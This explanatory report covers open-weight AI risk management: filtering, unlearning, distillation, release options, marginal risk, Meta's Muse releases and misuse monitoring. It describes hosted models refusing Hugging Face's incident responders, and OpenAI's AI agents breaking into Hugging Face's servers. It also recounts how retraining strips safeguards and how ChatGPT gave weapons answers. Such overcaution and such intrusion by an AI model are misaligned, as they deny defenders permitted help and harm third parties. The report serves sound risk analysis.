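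OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data with filters reused from GPT-4o, but it does not say how much text they removed. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, this filtering was ineffective. The retrained version's high scores on questions about biological threats also suggest that plenty of relevant knowledge remained. How well filtering works evidently depends on how the developer does it. Outsiders can't work out what went wrong with gpt-oss, because model cards often leave out how much data the developer filtered and how much computing power it used to do so.

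### Removing knowledge after training

Filtering has to happen before training, so a developer with a finished model would have to retrain it. Unlearning trains the finished model further, to do badly on hazardous text while keeping its other abilities. One common method, representation misdirection, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random direction whenever it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking, a related method, pushes the activity away from the pattern the text normally produces.

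Both can work well until someone retrains the model. In Deep Ignorance, circuit breaking beat filtering on the multiple-choice hazard test, but it quickly stopped working after further training on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology.

Tamper-resistant training tries to fix this by repeatedly simulating an attacker who retrains the model, then adjusting the weights so that the simulated attack achieves less. O'Brien and colleagues left the best-known version out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had found that it resisted retraining poorly, made the model's writing worse and damaged unrelated abilities.

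| Method | When the developer applies it | Further training that undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | After main training | A few hundred steps at most |
| Unlearning | After main training | Usually a few hundred steps or fewer |
| Tamper-resistant training | After main training | Several hundred steps, for the best defences that outsiders have attacked |
| Data filtering | Before main training | About 10,000 steps, for a 6.9-billion-parameter model |

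These figures are rough because researchers use different models and process different amounts of text in each step. An attacker who can run 100 steps can usually run several thousand, so the differences among the first three rows hardly matter.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found a good explanation for why unlearning is so easy to reverse. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly, even on Korean text. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual one learned the language much faster, because most of what it had originally learned was still in its weights.

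An auditor who only tests a model's answers can't confirm that the developer has removed knowledge from it, because a model that still has the knowledge can give the same answers as one that doesn't. The auditor has to train the model further to tell the two apart.

### The best work of 2026

Two teams have since improved on filtering whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for weapons because small models know too little about weapons to measure a loss. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens, because a harmless document can contain a few hazardous sentences and models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages. The filter either stops the model from learning to predict the tokens it marks or replaces them with a placeholder.

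The largest model tested had 1.8 billion parameters. With token filtering, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, it matched an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Filtering also had a greater effect on larger models. The filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to understand a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

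Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with a kind of unlearning during training. They removed the most medical fifth of the text, and then, once every 50 training steps, used some of the removed documents to push the model towards worse predictions. They measured how much medical text it took to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. For models with about one billion parameters, the results were:

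| Method | Medical text needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 |

A twentyfold improvement from such a simple change is impressive, and it reduced performance on ordinary biology only slightly more than document filtering did. But two million tokens is only the length of a few hundred research papers. The advantage also shrank as the attack went on, and after about 16 million tokens the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than the token-filtered one.

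These amounts are far below the 305 million tokens in Deep Ignorance partly because the tests differ. Glarou and Jaggi only tested whether their models could predict medical text as well as before, which may depend largely on vocabulary and style, while Deep Ignorance tested whether the model could answer questions. A developer can make the same filter look strong or weak by choosing between these tests.

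Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict protein sequences instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters, then restored the lost performance by training on what they had removed. This cost at most about $80 at the largest size. The filter also affected virus families unevenly, which the averages did not show. On one test of predicting the effects of mutations, most of the loss came from a single family, and some others showed almost none.

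The evidence conflicts on whether filtering is harder to undo in bigger models. In the protein models, the effort needed to recover the filtered knowledge rose steeply with size. In Glarou and Jaggi's language models, the text needed to undo document filtering fell slightly, from 130,000 to 100,000 tokens, as the models grew ninefold. All of these models are far smaller than Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, so an auditor can't simply extrapolate from the published results.

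### Distilling an unlearned model

Lee and colleagues also found a way to make unlearning last, and it suits smaller versions particularly well. They took a model that had unlearned Korean and used it to teach English to a new student model with random starting weights. When the team later trained both models on Korean, the student learned much more slowly than the teacher, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The same thing happened when the team removed multiplication and division from models that could also add and subtract.

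This works because distillation copies only the teacher's outputs, so whatever is hidden in its weights isn't passed on. The distillation text contained Korean, but the student didn't learn the language because the teacher's predictions on Korean text were useless.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so the team also tested a cheaper method that damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation:

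starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α sets how much of the old model to discard, and β sets how strong the noise is. If α is 0, the student is a copy of the unlearned model, and if both are 1, it starts from scratch. Higher values of α made the removal last longer but needed more computing to repair the model. At the method's strongest setting, the removal was as durable as with perfect filtering. This took 60% to 80% of the computing needed for retraining, and the team had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

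Many developers already distil their smaller versions, so they would only have to add unlearning. A developer could remove the dangerous knowledge from a copy of its flagship, distil the smaller model from that copy, and keep the original for its hosted service. This would give the released model a more durable safeguard at little extra cost.

That plan still needs testing at a realistic scale. The language experiment used students with 100 million parameters, the same size as their teachers, while a real public version may be a small fraction of its teacher's size. When the team tried the damage-and-repair method on a 2-billion-parameter Google model and weapons-related questions, the removal lasted longer but general knowledge scores fell by nearly 5%. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to using too little text for the repair, and a large developer could use more.

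The same mechanism can also undo the effect of filtering if the teacher was trained on the hazardous documents that the developer removed from the student's training data. On-policy distillation could pass on more of that knowledge than ordinary distillation, because document filters don't screen the text that the student generates. Lee and colleagues didn't test an unfiltered teacher, so how much gets through is unknown. This matters for Muse Glimmer because of Muse Spark's chemical and biological rating.

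### What filtering leaves in place

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the right paper's abstract but hardly at all without it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and gave it the abstract.

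O'Brien and colleagues argue that someone who can find the right passage gains little from having a model read it. The novice trial described earlier offers some support, since AI gave no advantage on a virology task for which everyone had the key paper. But a model with web access can find the passage itself, which a novice may be unable to do.

Strict filtering also removes useful science. Chen and colleagues found that an overly aggressive filter did the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology. A narrower filter would spare more of this knowledge, but *Open Technical Problems* suggests that removing a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than removing a niche topic, so the developer has to choose between useful science and durable protection. Hosted services can avoid this choice by giving approved scientists a model connected to a database of the missing material.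 Some researchers also train models to store hazardous knowledge in a separate group of parameters, which the developer can keep for trusted users and delete from the public version.

Dangerous knowledge about hacking is harder to filter out than dangerous knowledge about biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it, and that skill draws on general programming ability, which developers work hard to improve. *Open Technical Problems* treats filtering for cyber skills as an open question. An auditor should therefore not count a filter tested only on biology as a safeguard against hacking.

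Filtering the training data also doesn't make a model less likely to comply with harmful requests. Removing toxic text has sometimes made models easier to manipulate, apparently because the tendency to comply, unlike a fact about a virus, doesn't come from a small set of documents. A filtered model still needs refusal training, and the developer has to test it.

### What to ask a developer who claims to have filtered

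"We filtered the training data" could describe any of these pipelines, including the one that achieved nothing. If the developer can't give details, the auditor should treat the model as unfiltered and rely on worst-case fine-tuning. Otherwise, the auditor can ask:

- Which subjects did the filter target, and what share of documents and tokens did it remove at each stage of training?
- How many hazardous documents did it miss, and how many harmless ones did it remove, in a sample of real training text that experts had labelled?
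- Did it work in every language in the training data? The web text in Deep Ignorance was in English, and so were the terms on its word list.
- Did it cover the later stages too, including example answers, text written by other models and material for reinforcement learning?
- If the model is a student, had the teacher gone through the same filtering or through unlearning? What text did the developer use for distillation?
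- How does the model compare with an unfiltered one trained in the same way? A pair of small models would do if a full-sized pair costs too much. Without such a pair, a low hazard score may only mean that the model is weak.
- What are the results for each hazardous subject separately, on questions that a model can't answer by eliminating options?
- How well does the model do when it has the relevant papers or a search tool?
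- How much further training restores the knowledge, in tokens and in dollars, and was the score still rising when the test stopped?
- How much ordinary biology and chemistry did the model lose?

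## Deciding whether and how to release

Once an auditor has established what a model can do and which of its safeguards would still work after someone downloads the model, the developer has to decide who gets it and in what form. The options include more than open or closed release, and they differ most in how much the developer can undo if the decision turns out to be wrong.

### The options, from closed to open

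| Option | What outsiders get | What the developer can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | At most a description and some test results | Nothing to take back, and it can still release later |
| Vetted users | Approved organisations use the model, sometimes with lighter filters | Any user's access |
| Hosted service | Anyone with an account uses the model, behind classifiers and monitoring | Any user's access, or the whole service |
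| Hosted fine-tuning | Customers train their own copy on the developer's servers | Any copy, or the training service |
| Smaller weights only | Anyone can download a smaller version, while the strongest model stays hosted | Access to the strongest model, but not the smaller one |
| Full weights | Anyone can download the strongest model | Nothing |

The table runs from most control to least, but an option with more control isn't always safer. A weak open-weight model can be safer than a strong hosted one with poor filters. A version for vetted users may also answer questions that the public version refuses, as OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind-6 does for approved biology organisations.

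A developer that withholds a model can still release it later, when tests or defences have improved. Until then, nobody else benefits from the model or can check the developer's claims about it.

Hosted fine-tuning lets a company adapt a model to its own work without holding the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that customers can use it to override the model's safety training. It is still a smaller step than it sounds, because the developer can inspect the training data, run a classifier around the adapted copy and delete the copy if something goes wrong.

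Tse and colleagues also mention letting approved users download the weights. An auditor should judge this option almost as strictly as a public release, even though the users are vetted, because a single leaked copy would make the weights public.

Even a hosted release isn't completely reversible. After a developer withdraws the model, people still have the answers they received, and competitors may have trained their own models on those answers.

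Developers can release the weights under a licence that forbids some uses, but this mostly restrains companies with legal departments. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's earlier open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. An auditor shouldn't count a licence as a safeguard against someone planning a crime.

### What people gain from open weights

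CBS News reports that open-weight models tend to be cheaper than closed ones, but running one at scale can take a lot of computing power and expertise, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Small models avoid much of that expense. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Meta found Muse Glimmer fast enough for fluid conversation on consumer hardware, with no cloud service or network connection. Running locally also suits users whose data can't leave the building, such as hospitals with patient records.

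Some of the most useful safety research requires a model's weights, including studies of its internal activity and most of the experiments described earlier on removing safeguards and dangerous knowledge. With the weights, speakers of languages that large companies neglect can also train a model further on their own texts. Outsiders usually still can't repeat the original training, because most developers keep the data and code private.

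Nobody has measured the total economic benefit well. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they argued from open-source software instead, which is expected to add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, according to one economic study. They also cite GitHub, a site where programmers share code, which counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as the year before. That count doesn't measure the projects' value, and many of them presumably use models far too weak to concern an auditor.

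The best evidence of a benefit to defenders comes from July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with hosted frontier models, which meant sending them large volumes of real attack commands. The providers' safety filters blocked these requests, according to the company's account as quoted by The Stack. The team then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attack data away from outside companies.

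Hugging Face complained that the hosted models "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker" (Fortune, 2026) and that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy" (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). It didn't name the models that had refused, but CBS News gives Claude Opus and Fable as examples.

This is strong evidence that over-refusal can hurt defenders when they most need help, but it's only one case. GLM-5.2 was useful because it accepted attack material that the hosted services blocked, and it would presumably accept the same material from an attacker. Most of the repair work was conventional. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists steps such as revoking the affected credentials, tightening controls on its computing clusters and making alerts reach staff faster. Hosted providers could offer similar help to security teams they had approved in advance,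 though a company already under attack may have no time to apply.

The attack is also evidence against treating closed models as the safe choice, because the agents belonged to OpenAI and did damage without anyone publishing their weights.

### Marginal risk

Developers that publish weights often defend the decision by pointing to marginal risk, as Meta did for Muse Glimmer. It is the difference between two risks:

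marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it doesn't

Some misuse would happen even without the release, because attackers can already use other models, search engines and textbooks. If they can download Kimi K3 today, withholding a slightly weaker model doesn't hinder them, but it does deprive a clinic or a student who wanted the weaker model. Suppose 1,000 people a year would try to misuse a new model, and 950 of them would do just as well with one that is already available. Withholding the new model could then hinder at most 50 of them. A developer that ignored this argument would hold back many harmless models without improving safety.

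But it depends on a fair comparison, and Tse and colleagues note that most current evaluations don't make one systematically. For the comparison to be fair, the older model must be about as capable as the newer one after retraining, as cheap and easy to run, and able to handle the same kinds of input.

Comparing an open model with a closed one can understate the risk of releasing the open one, because attackers don't already have a dangerous ability that a working classifier blocks. If an open model matches a hosted model's score on virology questions, its release may still add a lot of risk, since it offers the same knowledge without the filter.

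Critics have two more general objections. One is that small steps accumulate, as Wallace and colleagues warned. If five releases in a row each raise the total risk by 4%, the combined increase is:

1.04⁵ − 1 ≈ 0.22, or 22%

After ten such releases the increase is 48%.

The other objection is that the baseline includes careless releases. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss as resting on "a moving target". Within weeks of that release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. A third developer could then compare its model with theirs and find no added risk. One developer that tests nothing therefore makes release easier to justify for every later developer. Nobody can recall the weights, so the baseline falls only if defences improve, for example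 if DNA suppliers screen every order.

An auditor can therefore use marginal risk to judge whether withholding a model would help, but still needs a fixed standard, such as an expert's score, to judge whether the model is safe.

Developers should judge the benefits of a release, like its risks, by what it adds to what is already available. People often compare the marginal risk of one release with the benefits of open models in general. But if attackers can already get most of what a new model offers, so can hospitals, researchers and small companies, and releasing it adds little benefit too.

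### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how little room for error there can be. Suppose releasing a model's weights would bring benefits worth $1 billion, but might also help someone cause a disaster costing $1 trillion. The release breaks even when the added probability of the disaster, multiplied by the loss, equals the benefit:

break-even probability = $1 billion / $1,000 billion = 0.1%

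On average, the release does more good than harm as long as it adds less than 0.1% to the chance of the disaster.

No audit can measure a probability that small. Suppose ten groups try to cause such a disaster in the year after the release, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without the model. If the model raises that chance to 1.1 in 1,000, the probability of at least one success rises by about 0.1 percentage points, which cancels the entire benefit. A randomised trial would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and the largest laboratory trial so far had 153 people in total.

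The figures also depend on which alternative the developer compares release with. If a hosted service would already deliver $800 million of the benefit, opening the weights adds only $200 million, and the break-even probability falls to 0.02%. An auditor should therefore ask what each step towards openness adds over the step before it, because comparing full release with no release overstates the benefit.

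Delay can be worth a lot when a decision is irreversible. If the $1 billion would arrive evenly over two years, waiting three months for more tests costs $125 million. Suppose there is a 5% chance that those tests would reveal a flaw, and that the flaw would have added one percentage point to the chance of the disaster. Waiting then avoids an expected loss of:

0.05 × 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $500 million

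In this example the developer should wait. The answer changes if a rival is about to publish an equally dangerous model, because waiting would then prevent much less harm. Developers who expect this have a real reason to hurry, but they also have a strong incentive to believe it.

The developer's own break-even point is usually different from society's. Suppose a company would earn the full $1 billion but could lose at most $100 billion, because that is all it has. The company would break even at an added probability of 1%, ten times society's break-even point. This is a reason for someone other than the developer to have a say in the decision, even if the developer is honest.

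The calculation is still somewhat useful when nobody knows the probability of a disaster, because it shows which assumption the decision depends on. An audit can sometimes change that assumption a lot. If it finds that the model is clearly less capable than older open models even with its safeguards removed, a large added risk is unlikely. The developer should be much more cautious if the audit finds a dangerous ability that no available model has, even if the probability of a disaster remains a guess.

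### The 2026 argument over open weights

Since no measurement can settle the question, people tend to argue from the mistake they fear most. In an essay published on 10 August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described one entity having too much control over AI as the biggest risk, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* summarises his remedy as distributing the technology broadly.

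This argument deserves more attention than people who work on misuse usually give it. A risk assessment that counts only weapons and hacking leaves out the harm that a company or government could do with a monopoly on powerful AI, and a monopoly might be as hard to reverse as a release of weights. Fortune (2026) reports that critics derided the essay as fantastical. A more specific problem is that the argument supports having several strong models in many hands but doesn't show that any particular model is safe to publish. Running the largest open models also requires expensive hardware, so publishing the weights spreads power less evenly than it may seem.

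Zuckerberg also has commercial and political aims. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) notes that he uses the essay to ask the US government to reduce regulatory obstacles to open models. But Axios reports that he also promised a check on his own company, by giving Meta's independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release meets them.

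Technology companies made a more practical case in an open letter dated 24 July 2026. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* lists 25 organisations as signatories, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by early August, including OpenAI, which signed later. The companies accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

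The attack on Hugging Face, which became public little more than a week before the letter, supports both points. Many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. However, it fits hacking much better than biology, because a defender who finds a flaw in a program can often repair it within days, while a hospital that knows how a new virus works still has to wait for a vaccine.

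Anthropic didn't sign. Days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that it seemed "at least as likely to me that the opposite will be true", CBS News reports. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* quotes the company as supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities".

Anthropic's condition follows from the evidence on safeguards, since the only reliable protection in an open model is that it lacks the dangerous ability. Deciding what counts as dangerous is difficult. The same Astral Codex Ten essay calls Anthropic's statement ambiguous, because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, a strict reading could rule out every strong open coding model. That would benefit Anthropic,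 which sells access to closed models.

Özcan and colleagues would make openness depend on demonstrated safety instead of ideology, precedent or commercial pressure. They propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In some high-stakes fields, only verified users might get the weights, and only for approved purposes. They point out that, because no common standard exists, one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. This is the most sensible of the positions in principle, but safety is hard to demonstrate. Worst-case tests can't prove that a model is safe, so someone still has to decide how much evidence is enough.

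An Astral Codex Ten essay argues for waiting. Closed models have stayed about six months ahead of open ones, which gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. AI would also presumably make a bioterrorist twice as effective before making one a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would come first and governments would then act. The essay acknowledges the argument's main weakness: bioterrorism is so rare that AI could pass from the lower level of danger to the higher one without anyone attempting an attack.

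Waiting has a second weakness for open weights, because a ban after the first attack would stop new releases but leave every earlier model in circulation. The warning period may also be shorter than six months, since Epoch AI's more recent average was four. Waiting is reasonable for hacking, where small attacks happen all the time and would reveal a change, but it is much riskier for biology.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. A developer can at least vary the evidence it requires by type of harm, demanding more about biology than about hacking before it releases a model openly.

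### Meta's decisions from Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

Meta has moved along this range of options several times. In July 2025, after years of publishing its Llama models, Zuckerberg said the company had to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'*, reported that he cited risks from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The company then made these choices in 2026:

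| Date | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Muse Spark | Hosted only |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Weights, under a permissive licence |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | Weights, under a licence with limited commercial terms |
| As of October | Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest models | Hosted only |

Keeping Muse Spark closed in April made sense, since Meta could not rule out high chemical and biological risk before safeguards were applied. Meta wrote that its mitigations and deployment safeguards reduced catastrophic risks to acceptable levels "for release in Meta AI", its own hosted service, but that reasoning didn't extend to releasing the weights. Publishing the distilled Muse Glimmer, which Meta had rated moderate or lower in every risk category it assessed, was a reasonable compromise.

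Publishing a small model first can work as a trial if the developer watches what happens and remains willing to stop. Meta's sequence doesn't look much like a trial, because Zuckerberg promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a later version of the hosted model, on the day Glimmer came out, before anyone could have learned from that release.

Meta kept the promise 66 days later by releasing Muse Spark Open. Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026), citing SiliconANGLE, reports that the model is based on Muse Spark 1.2, with further safety training for use outside Meta's controls. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the company tested the model for the most severe risks and found that it met the thresholds for release. The announcement itself gives no ratings but refers readers to a model card, and Meta promises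 a full evaluation report.

The extra training is the weakest part of this case, because an attacker can remove its effects after downloading the model. If Muse Spark needed deployment safeguards in April to be acceptable, an auditor would want to know why a successor no longer needed them in October. There are several possible answers:

- Meta may have found, with better tests, that the dangerous abilities were weaker than it had feared in April.
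- It may have removed some of the dangerous knowledge from the open version.
- It may have relied on marginal risk. Kimi K3 had already beaten the original Muse Spark on some biology tests, and on one coding test it scored 85 against 76.4 for Muse Spark Open.
- It may have changed its standard. Meta assessed the model under its "Superintelligence Scaling Framework", while the April assessment used an "Advanced AI Scaling Framework".

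These answers would justify very different levels of confidence. The first two mean that the model is less dangerous than it seemed, while the third means only that other developers had already released comparable models. An auditor should look for the rating before safeguards, the results of worst-case fine-tuning and a direct explanation of what changed.

The size of Muse Spark Open offers some protection, but less than the number of parameters suggests. Meta optimised it to run on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them, which leaves at most about 10 bits for each of its 816 billion parameters. Only 42 billion parameters are active for each token, so the computers don't have to read the whole model to produce each one. Most casual users won't buy two such computers, but a small company or a criminal group could. Several companies also rent out access to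 the model. They could add their own classifiers, but an attacker can choose a company that doesn't.

Meta has kept the Muse Wonder models hosted, so it again has an open model and a stronger closed one, as it did in August. The open model is now 27 times as large as the August one.

### Thinking Machines' two questions

Thinking Machines Lab published its Inkling models after finding that they were unlikely to add materially to the risk from existing open models. For future releases, the lab looks beyond this marginal risk and considers both whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it. The same hacking ability does less damage if organisations repair their systems quickly and can catch attacks in progress.

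Defenders have to work with capable models to prepare for them, but every new group of users increases the chance that someone misuses the model. Thinking Machines suggests widening access in stages, through options such as monitored access to a hosted model, hosted fine-tuning and vetted access for defenders. At each stage, the developer should choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model that is too risky to publish this year might be acceptable later, once defences have improved.

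This plan makes good use of the fact that a developer can release a model's weights later but can never take them back. But it is vague about timing. Thinking Machines says the stages must move quickly enough for defenders' lessons to stay relevant, but a stage that lasts only a few weeks may end before anyone has found or repaired much. Few attackers will reveal themselves on a monitored service if they know the weights are coming soon.

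### The November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues give more definite instructions in a framework they published in November 2026. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise focused on AI safety, and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models. Their framework sorts models into three zones.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model to do harm | Publish the weights, with basic safety practices and documentation, and watch for problems through the available feedback channels |
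| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further measures | Restrict the release or stage it, for example by giving access to vetted researchers, or by hosting the model while considering whether to publish the weights |
| Red | Unacceptable, because the model crosses a "red line" for a particular kind of harm | Suspend or postpone the release and reassess the model |

If a model's weights are already public when it turns out to belong in the red zone, the developer can't follow the instruction in the last row, so others have to respond instead.

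Tse and colleagues consider four things when deciding whether a model crosses a threshold: where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. A model crosses when the first three together create more risk than society can absorb. They conclude that an open model should cross at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them all. They also assume that attackers will share their work, so once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards and published the result, people with no skill can download it.

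These zones clearly improve on comparing a model only with its latest rivals. The green zone covers modified versions as well as the one the developer publishes, so a model that is safe only because it refuses can't qualify. The yellow zone also reflects a problem that many release policies leave out. Developers of hosted models usually manage risk in that zone by checking who the users are and filtering what they send and receive, but they can't do either when someone runs the model at home.

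The framework is less helpful near the boundaries between zones. Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgment on the four factors and give no formula for combining them, so two careful teams could put the same model in different zones. OpenAI also described its decision about gpt-oss as holistic, which left outsiders with the same problem. Z.ai has a direct interest in where the boundaries fall, because it publishes some of the strongest open models.

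Deciding how much to test an open model by comparing it with the closed frontier could mislead an auditor, because the frontier keeps rising. A model that is well below it in 2027 may be more capable than any model of 2025, when developers first added stricter protections. Tse and colleagues suggest this approach, with the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the closed frontier, standardised tests for those level with it, and lighter checks for those well below it. They partly recognise the problem, since they also tell developers to review periodically whether growing capabilities have changed the right threshold for release.

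Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is an example of a staged release. Citing the risk of misuse, the company first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered a hosted service, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This gave the partners time to find problems while Z.ai could still fix them, an advantage over publishing the weights on the first day.

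It is harder to judge whether the stages could have changed the outcome. If Z.ai would have published the weights whatever the partners found, the evaluations affected only the release date. A developer can make its stages more convincing by writing down beforehand which findings would stop the next stage. For a model like GLM-5.3, such a finding might be a certain score on a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards removed, or a serious flaw that outside testers can exploit and the company can't repair. The developer should also name someone who can enforce the decision and whose pay doesn't depend on the release.

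## Watching for misuse after release

Once a model is public, people ask it things that nobody thought to test. A developer that hosts the model can see many of those requests and change the service in response. But if the developer has published the weights, it may never learn of misuse, and when it does, it usually hears from journalists, researchers or the police.

### What the developer of a hosted model can do

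Monitoring works better on accounts than on single requests, because most flagged requests are harmless. Suppose a monitor flags half of all hazardous requests and 1 in 2,000 harmless ones. In a month, a user who sends 20 hazardous requests gets ten flags on average, and one who sends 1,000 harmless requests gets half a flag. If staff read only the accounts with five or more flags, they will see 99% of the first kind of user and about 1 in 5,800 of the second. On a service with a million users of the second kind, that is about 170 accounts, few enough for staff to read.

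In practice, flags fall mostly on virologists and medical students, so reviewers need to know what ordinary research looks like. The method also fails when someone splits the requests among many accounts, or when a business customer's contract bars the developer from recording what users typed.

When reviewers find misuse, the developer can suspend the account and retrain the classifier on what got through. The new classifier may block more legitimate work or miss something the old one caught, so the developer should test it on the old hazardous prompts, a fresh set and the harmless look-alikes before switching over. The developer should also run these tests on each new version of the model, because an update can lose refusals, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra.

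Developers also pay outsiders to report flaws. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that got GPT-5 to answer ten biology and chemistry questions. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company web pages, recorded an OpenAI post titled "OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty" dated 9 July 2026. If a prize goes unclaimed, an auditor should ask how many skilled people tried for it, because the result is less reassuring if few did.

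As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, after the US government ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic was responding to the order, not to a discovery of misuse, but the case shows that a company can switch off even its strongest models for everyone.

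### Older and fallback models

Fixing the newest model does little good if older ones stay available. According to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, developers responded to reports of chatbots giving biological weapons advice by saying that many of the tests had used earlier versions and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious prompts. That response is adequate only if users can no longer reach the earlier versions.

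A neglected model can account for most of a service's hazardous answers even if few people use it. Suppose 98% of hazardous requests go to a flagship that fails on 1 in 1,000, and 2% go to an old model that fails on 49%, the rate NBC News found for ChatGPT's fallback model. The overall failure rate is:

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.49 ≈ 1.1%

The old model produces about 91% of the hazardous answers. Attackers would make this worse by seeking it out.

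Monitoring can differ between models too. Главком's *ChatGPT видавав інструкції зі створення біозброї сотням користувачів* mentions that OpenAI deployed a separate monitoring system for two models, o3 and o4-mini. An auditor should therefore ask for a list of every model users can still reach, including through cloud partners and automatic fallbacks, with each model's filters, last test and retirement date.

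### The Wall Street Journal's account of ChatGPT

On 25 July 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT about biological weapons and poisons, and that some had received usable answers. The story is based partly on OpenAI's own statements and partly on unnamed sources.

| Claim | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry at its launch in 2025 | OpenAI's published system card |
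| Most of the requests concerned poisons | OpenAI, in its reply to the Journal |
| Hundreds of users asked how to make biological weapons or poisons | The Journal, citing current and former AI company employees, policy advisers and weapons researchers |
| Some users got step-by-step answers that a high-school biology student could follow | Employees |
| Outside experts judged some of the answers "deadly accurate" | People familiar with the matter |
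| OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities | The Journal's reporting |
| OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025 | The Journal's reporting |

OpenAI replied that it trains its models to decline harmful requests, tests them before release, and can detect and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information. It also said it refers cases to law enforcement when it judges the danger credible, according to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*. Pearl adds that the Journal didn't fully explain how OpenAI detected the requests but strongly implied that they came from real users, not testers.

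Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this coverage. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* says that OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests, while CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) gives the impression that ChatGPT answered hundreds of them. That count also includes only the users who came to light. The coverage doesn't separate GPT-5's answers from those of GPT-5 mini, the weaker fallback model, which may have written some of them.

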